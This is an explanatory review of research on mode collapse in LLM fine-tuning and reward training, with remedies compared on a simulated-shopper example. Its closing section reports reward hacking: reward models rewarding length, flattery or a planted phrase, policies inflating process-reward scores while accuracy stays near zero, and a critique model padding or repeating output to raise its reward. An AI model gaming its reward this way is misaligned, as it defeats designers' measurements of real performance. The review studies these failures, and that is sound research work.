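Some models produce more varied output than the people they imitate. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided the model's collision probability by that of the human data in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

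The researchers tested four instruction-following models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with two to four billion parameters, on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of the programs, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. With enough human examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below.

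The researchers explain how SFT on limited data can produce either error. If $p$ is the human distribution, $q$ is the distribution that a model learns and $b$ is the average error over many training runs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a q(a)^2\Big]-\sum_a p(a)^2=\text{variance}+\|b\|^2+2\sum_a p(a)\,b(a)$$

Variation between runs and the squared error both make the model more repetitive. The last term can outweigh them if the model gives too little probability to common human answers. Suppose people split 80 to 20 between two answers, and every training run produces a model that splits 60 to 40. The collision probability is 0.68 for people and 0.52 for the model, so the model is too varied.

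Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence, which SFT reduces. The bound can be loose. For a policy that clicks in 98% of steps, types in 1% and leaves in 1%, the forward KL from the shoppers' frequencies in the 902 test steps is about 0.14. This allows a gap of up to 0.38, but the actual gap is about 0.19.

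A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers, because swapping the probabilities of a common answer and a rare one leaves the collision probability unchanged. A small enough forward KL rules out such a swap.

These experiments did not test stories or essays, but Skobelev and colleagues review earlier studies of writing, including one in which stories that people wrote with AI assistance were more alike. They also cite Kirk and colleagues, who found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety in general instruction following. Another study in the review found that some model families lost the most variety during SFT and others during later training on human preferences, so less varied writing is not reliable evidence of reinforcement learning.

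### When less variety does no harm

Losing variety can be an improvement if the model stops giving wrong answers. A person who asks for the sum of two numbers needs one correct result and usually gains nothing from seeing five ways to calculate it. d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that some alternative solutions that pass the same check may be riskier or more expensive.

A base model's lead after 128 attempts also has little practical value if nobody can tell which attempt is right. When users get only one attempt and can't check it, pass@1 matters more. Results at large $k$ matter more in programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to estimate what a model can do, rather than how useful it is in practice.

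Whether repetition matters can also depend on the task. If a meal planner always suggests the same good recipe, its user may not mind until an ingredient runs out. But if a simulator of shoppers or survey respondents loses an uncommon answer, that is already an error, because the simulator's purpose is to estimate how often people give that answer.

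## What brings the rare actions back, and at what cost?

Reward training keeps more rare actions when it starts from a model that already imitates people. In *Customer-R1* and *Shop-R1*, models given supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reward training found far more exits than models given reward training alone. Researchers have also proposed changes to reward training, but they tested them on mathematics, code and other tasks where one question can have several correct answers. A shopping log records only one action at each step, so several of these methods have less effect or none there.

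| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| SFT before reward training | The policy never tries the action | Shopping data, mathematics |
| Inverse probability scaling | Expected reward favours a single outcome | Puzzles with many solutions, molecules |
| Distribution matching | Expected reward favours a single outcome | Optimisation problems, mathematics |
| Rehearsal with forward KL | Training erases earlier skills | Database queries, mathematics |
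| Future-KL correction | The usual KL penalty ignores later tokens | Mathematics |
| Differential smoothing | Likely correct answers gain the most | Number puzzles, mathematics |
| Strategy balancing | One solution method crowds out the others | Mathematics, science, code |

These remedies keep the same definition of a correct action, unlike difficulty scaling or a penalty for unnecessary tool calls, which change what the model is rewarded for.

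### Starting from imitation

SFT makes the policy try rare actions often enough for GRPO to reinforce them. If it raises an action's probability from 1% to 30%, the share of groups of eight that contain the action rises from 7.7% to 94%. The action's influence on training grows about 16-fold at a step where it is the right one.

Where the probability goes also matters. The next table extends the earlier estimate for *OPeRA*, again with a model that picks the right element in 28% of its clicks. The last two columns show the total advantage of all exits the policy tries in one pass over the data.

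| Probability of leaving | Steps where the person left | Steps where the person clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 1% everywhere | +35 | −190 |
| 30% where people left, 1% elsewhere | +554 | −190 |
| 30% where people left, 3% elsewhere | +554 | −555 |

Training discourages leaving overall in the first row and encourages it in the second. In the third, the two totals cancel, even though the policy leaves ten times as often on the right pages as on the wrong ones. SFT therefore has to teach the model both that people leave and which pages make them leave.

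SFT doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. If 70% of people on a page click the same button and 30% leave, that policy still clicks every time. Even if the model matches these proportions exactly after SFT, GRPO makes leaving more likely when the recorded person left and less likely, by the same amount on average, when the person clicked. Clicks are more common, so the probability of leaving falls from the first update. A KL penalty that uses the SFT model as its reference policy can slow or limit this decline. Without one, SFT only raises the rare action's starting probability, and how likely the action remains depends on when training stops.

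On pages where leaving is the most likely action, reward training and the goal of realistic behaviour both favour leaving, and the head start from SFT is enough. This may explain why adding reward training after SFT raised rather than lowered macro-F1 in *Customer-R1*, though that run also penalised wrong clicks.

The main drawback of SFT is that it needs records of what people did and, for a model that reasons before it acts, an explanation for each action. Another model wrote most of the explanations for *Customer-R1*, so the simulator learned partly from reasons that no shopper gave.

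### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes changing the objective. In ordinary reward training, an outcome's influence on the update is its reward advantage multiplied by its current probability, because the policy samples likely outcomes more often. *Inverse probability scaling* removes that multiplier by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome:

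$$\tilde r(a)=\frac{r(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The method treats $\pi(a)$ in this fraction as a constant when calculating the gradient. Otherwise the gradient would be zero, because the expected scaled reward is $\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)/\pi(a)=\sum_a r(a)$, which is the same for every policy that can produce all the outcomes.

Let $z_a$ be the adjustable score that determines the probability of outcome $a$, and $\bar r$ the average reward. The two methods change the score at these rates:

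$$\text{ordinary: } \pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)\qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b r(b)$$

The scaled rate is zero when $\pi(a)=r(a)/\sum_b r(b)$, so the policy settles at choosing each outcome in proportion to its reward. An outcome's score falls when it is more common than that and rises when it is less common. The paper proves that the policy converges to this point from any start if rewards are not negative and the policy can adjust each outcome's score freely.

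This result is useful for a shopping simulator. Under a match reward, the average reward for an action is the share of people who take it, $p(a)$, and these shares add up to 1. The scaled rate is then $p(a)-\pi(a)$, so the policy settles at taking each action exactly as often as people do.

SFT changes the scores at this same rate, so scaling a match reward in this way turns reward training into imitation. But when a model writes a reason before its action, SFT needs a particular reason for it to imitate, whereas the scaled reward depends only on the action, so the model could find its own reasons. No experiment in the paper tests this on human behaviour.

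### Why the published version would not help a shopping simulator

Nobody can easily calculate the total probability that a language model will choose an action after any of its possible reasons. The paper's algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates it from the share of rollouts in the group with the same outcome, then runs GRPO as usual. Suppose that eight rollouts include five copies of one correct answer, two copies of another and one wrong answer:

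| Answer | Copies | Ordinary advantage | Scaled reward | Advantage after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common | 5 | +0.38 | 1.6 | −0.32 |
| Correct, less common | 2 | +0.38 | 4.0 | +1.58 |
| Wrong | 1 | −2.65 | 0.0 | −1.58 |

Training now makes the less common answer more likely and the common one less likely. The drawback is that it discourages a correct answer and penalises the wrong one less than before.

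When a log has only one correct action, all the correct rollouts in a group have the same outcome and get the same scaled reward. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the scaling, just as it cancels a larger weight for typed text. On the shopping task with a plain exact-match reward, IPS-GRPO would therefore work the same as ordinary GRPO.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would restore the scaling, but small groups would still limit it. An action that appears in a group of eight has a share of at least one eighth, so the scaling can multiply its reward by at most eight, even if its true probability is 1%. For a page where everyone either leaves or clicks the same button, the average updates give these results:

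| People who leave | Groups of 8: policy settles at | Exact probabilities: policy settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | about 28% exits | 30% exits |
| 10% | no exits | 10% exits |
| 3.6% | no exits | 3.6% exits |

In general, groups of $G$ rollouts preserve an action only if more than $1/G$ of people take it. With 64 rollouts, that threshold is about 1.6%.

The method's own experiments used tasks better suited to it. The researchers trained Gemma 3 with four billion parameters on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with complete lists of valid solutions. They measured *recovery*, the share of all valid solutions that appeared among the trained model's samples, over five random seeds:

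| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, but the paper does not report what share of the samples were valid, so any loss of accuracy is unknown. The gains also vary with the settings. On the causal task, the researchers tried 15 combinations of group size and lower limit on the estimated probability, and recovery ranged from 17.6% to the headline figure of 43.9%. With groups of eight, raising the lower limit from 0.1 to 0.2, which weakens the correction, improved recovery from 27.5% to 42.0%. That doesn't fit the paper's explanation that strong limits hurt when groups are small.

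A separate test on designing drug-like molecules gives some evidence that quality need not fall. Within the same budget of 10,000 evaluations, the number of distinct molecules that scored above a high reward threshold rose from 418 to 1,580.

Choosing answers in proportion to their reward has another drawback when rewards are graded. If one excellent answer gets a reward of 1 and 100 mediocre ones get 0.1 each, the mediocre answers together get about 91% of the probability. With the *Shop-R1* reward, which gives at least 0.5 to any well-formed output, a simulator would spread its probability over a vast number of wrong actions. Designers must also decide which outputs count as the same outcome. In a grid experiment with two equally good destinations, a policy trained with IPS-GRPO kept visiting both but used only a few of the routes to each.

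### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a second term to GRPO, which compares how the policy ranks the rollouts in a group with how their rewards rank them. For rollout $i$, the target share $p_i$ and the policy's share $q_i$ are

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the average log-probability per token. Training minimises the usual GRPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the mean of $(p_i-q_i)^2$. The researchers intend this as a practical approximation to forward KL, which would require samples from the target itself. They use squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when $q_i$ is close to zero.

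The temperature $\alpha$ controls how much variety the target allows. If one of eight rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets 28% of the target at $\alpha=1$ but almost 100% at $\alpha=1/15$, the value used in the main experiments. Rollouts with equal rewards get equal shares at any temperature.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with seven billion parameters, mainly on optimisation problems such as finding a short route through many cities. In the next table, *quality* is how well a valid solution compares with a conventional solver's. Invalid solutions score zero.

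| Measure | GRPO | With distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, problems in text | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| Quality, problems in images | 38.4% | 43.1% |
| Quality, problems in images, 16 attempts | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| Average over six mathematics tests | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Seconds per training step | 109.2 | 125.2 |

The gains are moderate, and each training step takes about 15% longer. Matching alone, without the GRPO loss, barely improved on GRPO (38.5% on the problems in images).

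The evidence for greater variety is indirect, because the researchers did not count distinct solutions. Quality rose more with repeated attempts than it did under GRPO, which suggests that the attempts differed in useful ways. But the policy's entropy was lower than under GRPO, which the researchers interpret as confident reasoning along several different lines.

Averaging the log-probability per token also means that $q_i$ can differ widely from how often the policy produces an output. Take two outputs of 100 tokens, one with a typical probability of 0.90 per token and the other with 0.85. Their shares $q_i$ are 51% and 49%, but the policy produces the first about 300 times as often as the second. A simulator could therefore match its target closely within each group and still almost never leave. The method also cannot restore an action that is missing from the group, a limit the researchers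 acknowledge for correct solutions.

Its settings are hard to choose because the main text recommends $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.7 and $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1.2, while the appendix gives 2.0 and 1/15 as the best values.

### Rehearsing what the model could already do

Forward KL becomes practical if the target is an earlier version of the model, because designers can sample from that version before training starts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used this to stop reward training from erasing earlier skills. Their method has three steps:

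1. Sample eight answers to each training question from the original model.
2. Set aside the questions that it already answers reliably, for example at least six times out of eight, and store correct answers to them.
3. Train on the remaining questions with reward and no KL penalty, and on the reliable ones with only a divergence from the original model.

With forward KL, the third step raises the probability of the stored answers, which amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. This version needs no copy of the original model during training. The researchers also tried the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence.

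They trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write database queries. Bird is the benchmark closest to the training data, and Spider comes from other domains. *Single answer* means the answer the model produces by always choosing its most likely next token.

| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single answer | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
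| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Rehearsal with forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| Rehearsal with JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Rehearsal with JS on all questions | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Rehearsal recovered part of the loss in pass@16 without lowering single-answer accuracy. When Li and colleagues rehearsed all 8,958 questions instead of 2,248 (last row), pass@16 on Bird exceeded the original model's, but single-answer accuracy fell below that of GRPO.

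On Bird, reverse KL preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did, but it did worse on unfamiliar tasks. Average pass@k on six mathematics benchmarks was 60.4% before training on database queries. After training, it was 48.5% with reverse KL and 61.0% with forward KL. If the reverse-KL run applied its penalty to every question, as GRPO normally does, the runs differed both in the type of divergence and in whether the penalty was restricted to reliable questions. Results with intermediate divergences are better evidence that the type matters. As the divergence came closer to forward KL, pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider.

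This method would probably protect the wrong actions in a simulated shopper. It rehearses what the original model already gets right most of the time, which for a shopper is clicking. If the original model hardly ever leaves the shop, it would supply almost no exits to rehearse. Designers could store recorded human exits instead, which would amount to mixing SFT into reward training.

A related proposal keeps reverse KL but changes which tokens bear its cost. In the usual implementation, each token carries only its own penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that an early token also influences everything that follows, so it adds the later costs to the advantage of token $t$:

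$$A-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o_j\mid q,o_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_j\mid q,o_{<j})}$$

Suppose a simulator writes a reason that leads it to click on a page where the reference policy would usually leave. The usual penalty falls mainly on the tokens that express the click, while the paper's correction also penalises the reason. In the paper's main experiment with a large model, the correction improved pass@16 on mathematics and kept entropy higher than ordinary penalties did. It needs no extra network or passes through the model. But it can pull a simulator back towards leaving only if the reference policy leaves, so it too depends on SFT.

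### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

The simplest way to counter a loss of variety is to add a bonus for entropy, but this also encourages varied mistakes. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of such a bonus on four tasks with different numbers of correct solutions:

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Change in pass@8 with an entropy bonus |
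|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The bonus improved results on the tasks with the most solutions and worsened them on the others.

*Differential smoothing* therefore treats correct and wrong answers differently. For an answer $y$ with ordinary advantage $A$, the new advantage is

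$$A-\gamma_p\log\pi(y)\ \text{ if } y \text{ is correct},\qquad A+\gamma_n\log\pi(y)\ \text{ if } y \text{ is wrong}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every correct answer gains and every wrong one loses, and unlikely answers change the most. With the Countdown values ($\gamma_p=0.03$ and $\gamma_n=0.01$), a correct answer gains 0.6 if its log-probability is −20 and 1.8 if it is −60. Wrong answers with the same log-probabilities lose 0.2 and 0.6.

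The effect on the optimum is easiest to see in a simplified version, which uses the reference policy's probabilities in the bonus and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Correct answers then have probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1-\gamma_p/\beta}$$

If two correct solutions start at a ratio of 9:1, the ratio stays at 9:1 with $\gamma_p=0$, falls to 3:1 with $\gamma_p=\beta/2$ and reaches 1:1 with $\gamma_p=\beta$. A larger $\gamma_p$ would make the initially rarer solution the more common one. The practical algorithm uses the current policy's probabilities instead of the starting ones, so the bonus for an answer shrinks as that answer becomes more common.

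Gai and colleagues also offer a proof that their method matches or beats an entropy bonus on both correctness and variety. The printed inequality for variety is reversed, since the paper measures variety with a quantity that should be small and the theorem makes it larger. This may be a misprint, but the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

On Countdown, with a Qwen2.5 model of three billion parameters, pass@k was about 4% higher than with GRPO. In mathematics, with four models of up to eight billion parameters, pass@1 rose by 0.2% to 2.9% and pass@64 by 0.5% to 6.7%. A comparison with the base model over many more attempts gives a more detailed picture:

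| Attempts | GRPO's lead over the base model | Lead with differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 16 | +7.45 | +7.41 |
| 128 | +10.25 | +9.81 |
| 1,024 | +5.14 | +6.81 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

The method prevented the loss at very large numbers of attempts, but it brought no gain between 16 and 128.

The method needs little extra computation, since GRPO already calculates the probabilities. For a simulated shopper, however, $\pi(y)$ covers the whole output, including the written reason, so the bonus would mostly favour unusual or long explanations. With $\gamma_p=0.03$, a 60-token reason with a typical probability of 0.7 per token would add about 0.64 to the advantage of a correct answer, while choosing an exit with a probability of 1% would add only 0.14. The rule for wrong answers also penalises an unlikely exit on the wrong page more than a likely click on the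 wrong button.

### Balancing solution methods

The regulariser in Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, compares methods of solving a problem instead of individual answers. Before training, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, suggests four methods for each question. The model being trained then tries each of them. For method $i$, let $g_i$ be the average amount by which the log-probability of its correct solutions has grown since the start of training. The regulariser converts these values into shares and penalises uneven growth:

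$$s_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}},\qquad \text{penalty}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{equal shares}\,\|\,s\big)$$

The penalty's gradient with respect to $g_i$ is $s_i-1/m$, where $m$ is the number of methods. If four methods have grown by 2, 1, 0 and −1, their shares are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The penalty slows the first method and supports the last two, but barely affects the second, whose share is already close to 25%. If all four grow by the same amount, the penalty is zero, so the model can still improve overall.

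The regulariser compares growth, so it favours keeping the methods in their original proportions over making them equally common. That would suit a simulator that starts from SFT, since its original proportions come from people.

Huang and colleagues argue that an ordinary divergence penalty cannot do this job. They state a theorem that for a KL or JS penalty of fixed strength $\beta$, a large enough gap between the best reward and the next best makes the optimal policy choose the best method almost always. The formulas for the optimum confirm this for KL in both directions, but the size of the gap differs greatly. For two actions that are equally likely under the reference policy, the worse one falls below 1% at these gaps:

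| Penalty | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| JS divergence | $1.8\,\beta$ |
| Reverse KL | $4.6\,\beta$ |
| Forward KL | $49.5\,\beta$ |

The gap must therefore be more than ten times as large under forward KL as under reverse KL before the rare action becomes this unlikely. The theorem shows that no fixed penalty is safe for every reward, but penalties still differ in strength. The figure for JS is low, but Li and colleagues applied it only to questions where no reward opposed it, which helps explain why it worked for them.

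Huang and colleagues tested their method, which they call Mesh Learning, on three models. The results for Qwen3-4B are average accuracies over four attempts on two sets of competition problems (AIME), a broader mathematics test and a science test (GPQA):

| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with suggested methods | 43.3% | 40.0% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
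| GRPO with a KL penalty | 43.3% | 40.0% | 82.2% | 42.3% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

In the second row, suggesting the methods without balancing them made no difference, so the benefit seems to come from the balancing. But three of the row's four figures are identical to those for plain GRPO. That would be a surprising coincidence for two separately trained models, especially on a test with 500 problems, and the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on that test also match. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME 2026, is about four of 30 problems.

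Mesh Learning needs a capable second model to write the suggestions once, before training. It also needs correct solutions to the same question by more than one method. In a shopping log, where the person either clicked or left, only one action counts as correct at each step, so there would be nothing to balance. Designers would first have to group similar pages and treat every action people took on them as correct.

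## What do these shortcuts show about proxy rewards in general?

Wang and colleagues describe their simulator's failure to leave the shop as reward hacking, but the models that did leave also matched the log more often. Improving the reward is the right fix only if the reward caused the problem, so designers need a way to tell whether it did.

### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ its average reward by the measure that the designers care about. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

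$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot never scores higher for a result the owner values less, as long as it either always cleans a given room or never does.

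The problem returns if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner. One that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 by both measures, so the proxy favours it even though it is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version: if a policy can give actions any probability, two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same reward.

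Almost every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so hackability is a poor predictor of what will happen in training. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackable proxies relative to a reference policy. A proxy must first correlate with the true reward under that policy, which rules out proxies that were never reasonable. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

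Neither definition settles the shopping case, because nobody has specified the true reward. If we use macro-F1 as the true reward, reward training had the effect Skalse and colleagues describe: exact match rose while macro-F1 fell slightly. If we use fine-grained accuracy instead, it rose along with exact match. The definition based on a reference policy applies to the optimal policy for the proxy, and the reward-only simulator was far from optimal.

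### Three ways to lose an action

The reward may score individual outputs wrongly. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that spun in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. Anyone who watched it would see that its high score was undeserved.

The reward may also judge every output correctly when the goal concerns how often each output occurs. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Suppose 4% of people leave a page and the rest click the same button. A policy that leaves 4% of the time earns

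$$0.04\,r(\text{leave})+0.96\,r(\text{click})$$

The human-like policy's expected reward always lies between the reward for always leaving and the reward for always clicking, so no fixed pair of rewards can make it the single best policy. It can at best tie with every other policy, which happens when the two rewards are equal.

Finally, the policy may never try the missing action during training, even though the action would be rewarded. Korbak and colleagues treat loss of variety as a separate problem from a badly specified reward and from poor exploration, though they add that either can make it worse. A single policy can therefore have all three problems, and each needs its own test.

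| Problem | Test | Result that points to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | Read the outputs with the highest rewards | Many of them are bad |
| A goal about frequencies | Calculate the reward of a policy known to be good | It earns less than the trained policy, although each output has the right score |
| Missed reward | Restart training from a policy that already uses the missing action | The new run keeps the action and earns more |

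If the good policy earns more reward than the trained one, the calculation also shows that training did not reach the highest reward available.

### Testing the shopping simulator

Reading the highest-reward outputs would reveal little in *Customer-R1*, because its exact-match reward credits an action only if the shopper took it. The reward can be too strict, since it gives nothing for a plausible click on a neighbouring product. A correct action also earns full reward even if the written reason is nonsense. Neither flaw explains the missing exits, because an exit has no details to get wrong. If the scoring is at fault, the low weight for exits is a more likely cause, but GRPO probably cancelled most of its effect.

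The ideal comparison for the calculation is a policy that copies human frequencies on every page. Nobody can calculate its reward, because the log contains only one person's action for each page and history. The closest substitutes are the two models that began with SFT. Both had a far higher macro-F1 than the reward-only model and matched more actions, so exact match did not favour the collapsed policy, though this does not mean that it favours human frequencies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their policy still leans towards frequent, simple actions and can underpredict rarer ones. This would be expected if the reward kept pushing the policy towards the most likely action on each page.

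The run that applied reward after SFT resembles the restart test, and macro-F1 rose during it, which suggests that missed reward is the explanation. But only that run penalized wrong clicks, and the penalty alone could have protected exits. A clean test would use the same reward from both starting points and run long enough to show whether the exits last.

Missed reward is therefore the most likely main cause in *Customer-R1*, but the evidence does not rule out the other causes. The calculation gives the opposite result for the exact-match reward on the data from Zhang and colleagues. There the reward itself scores a constant policy higher than a more varied one, because always exiting would match more test actions than the model did after SFT, when it used all three types of action.

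### Reward models that favour length, formatting or agreement

Wrong scores are a much bigger problem when the reward comes from a network trained on human preferences. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ at

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Training widens the gap between the score of the preferred answer and the score of the other answer. If people mostly preferred the longer answer, a network can widen the gap by giving longer answers higher scores.

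A reward model can learn to rely on a phrase that merely tends to accompany preferred answers. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in a dialogue dataset and 20% of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both, so it no longer indicated quality. A standard reward model then picked the preferred answer in 59.2% of pairs, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested without the phrase. The researchers' method, which separates features that should determine the reward from those that should not, lost only 1.7 points.

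Natural cues have similar effects. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, rewrote the preferred answer in each training pair to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. They then measured how much the rewrites changed the gap between the two scores, and added a further amount if a rewrite made the rejected answer win. With $s$ as the resulting sensitivity, each pair's weight in training was

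$$w=\max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

A pair keeps a weight of 0.6 if its gap moves by 0.4 on average and the winner stays the same, but only 0.1 if its gap moves by 2.

Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, instead measures features such as length, variety of vocabulary and flattery, and penalises the reward model if its scores correlate with them. Both groups tested their models on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to choose the better of two answers. In the hard part of the benchmark, surface features are a poor guide to quality.

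| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM | 90.6% | 46.9% |

The smaller standard model did worse on hard pairs than guessing, which would be right half the time. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the model would score near 50% if the pairs were only difficult. Reweighting raised its accuracy to chance, which is an improvement but still leaves it a poor judge.

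When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%. The examples that encourage a shortcut change as the model learns, so designers can't simply delete suspicious ones beforehand.

PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery on RM-Bench, yet the model scored below chance on hard pairs. It may have relied on cues that the researchers did not measure, or on combinations of cues that a simple correlation would not show. On another benchmark, RewardBench, Ye and colleagues report 87.8% for PRISM and 83.6% for a standard model of similar size. The standard model's four category scores average 84.7%, so the gain is about three points instead of four.

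A policy trained on a reward model can learn the same shortcuts. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against *process reward models*, which score the steps of a solution. In one case, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. When the researchers rephrased solutions without changing the reasoning, a reward that had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 fell to 0.472, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain came from content, though not necessarily correct content.

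### What an average can hide

If action type $k$ makes up a share $s_k$ of the test and the policy gets a fraction $a_k$ of those cases right, its overall accuracy is

$$A=\sum_k s_k\,a_k$$

If the policy loses type $k$ completely, the average falls by $s_k a_k$, which is at most $s_k$. For an action with a 4% share, the loss is at most 4 points, even if the policy was perfect at it before.

Exits make up 4.4% of the shopping test. If a simulator that recognised 70% of them stopped recognising any, its overall accuracy would fall by 3.1 points. In a test of 902 steps, chance can shift an accuracy of about 40% by roughly that much in either direction. A rise of 5.1 points in accuracy on clicks would also offset this drop, because clicks are much more common than exits.

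By the same formula, a policy with overall accuracy $1-\varepsilon$ must get at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon/s_k$ of type $k$ right. For a type with a 4% share, overall accuracy must reach 98% to guarantee that the policy finds even half the cases. If the score instead averages recall over the three action types, missing every case of one type can lower it by up to 33 points.

A weighted reward can hide even more. At the weights in *Customer-R1*, a simulator that predicted every action in the dataset correctly would earn about 3.74 million, excluding the reward for format. The 208 exits would contribute 208 of that, or one part in 18,000, so someone who watched only the total during training would not notice if the simulator stopped predicting exits.

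Rewards that add up scores for several qualities have a similar weakness. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulated customers for a support service and grades their behaviour, timing, naturalness and consistency with the task. The paper warns in its appendix that a high total does not guarantee that a simulated customer followed every constraint of the scenario.

A reward model's average accuracy on test cases can also be a poor guide to how well a policy trained with it will perform. On mathematics, Yang and colleagues compared a standard reward model with InfoRM, a model designed to filter out information irrelevant to human preferences. The standard model scored the better solution higher in 67.9% of pairs, and InfoRM did so in 66.1%. But the policy trained with the standard model reached an accuracy of 67.8%, while the one trained with InfoRM fell from 66.9% before reinforcement learning to 48.0%.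 One likely reason is that training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates, even if such answers are rare in the test pairs.

### Is a better proxy enough?

Many researchers treat these failures as faults in the reward that better design can correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their structured reward reduces both reward hacking and reliance on trivial actions, although their final model still clicked on only about one in ten of the steps where people clicked. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a clearer success in open-ended writing. A rubric-based reward raised a repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while a redesigned reward that compared answers in pairs and changed during training lowered it to 7.52.

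But fixing a proxy reward often creates a new loophole. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques like the ones people write. When the reward measured recall, the model wrote an excessive number of critiques to cover everything a person might mention. The researchers switched to F1, which also counts precision, and after long training the model repeated identical critiques. The reward kept rising while the model's final judgements got worse.

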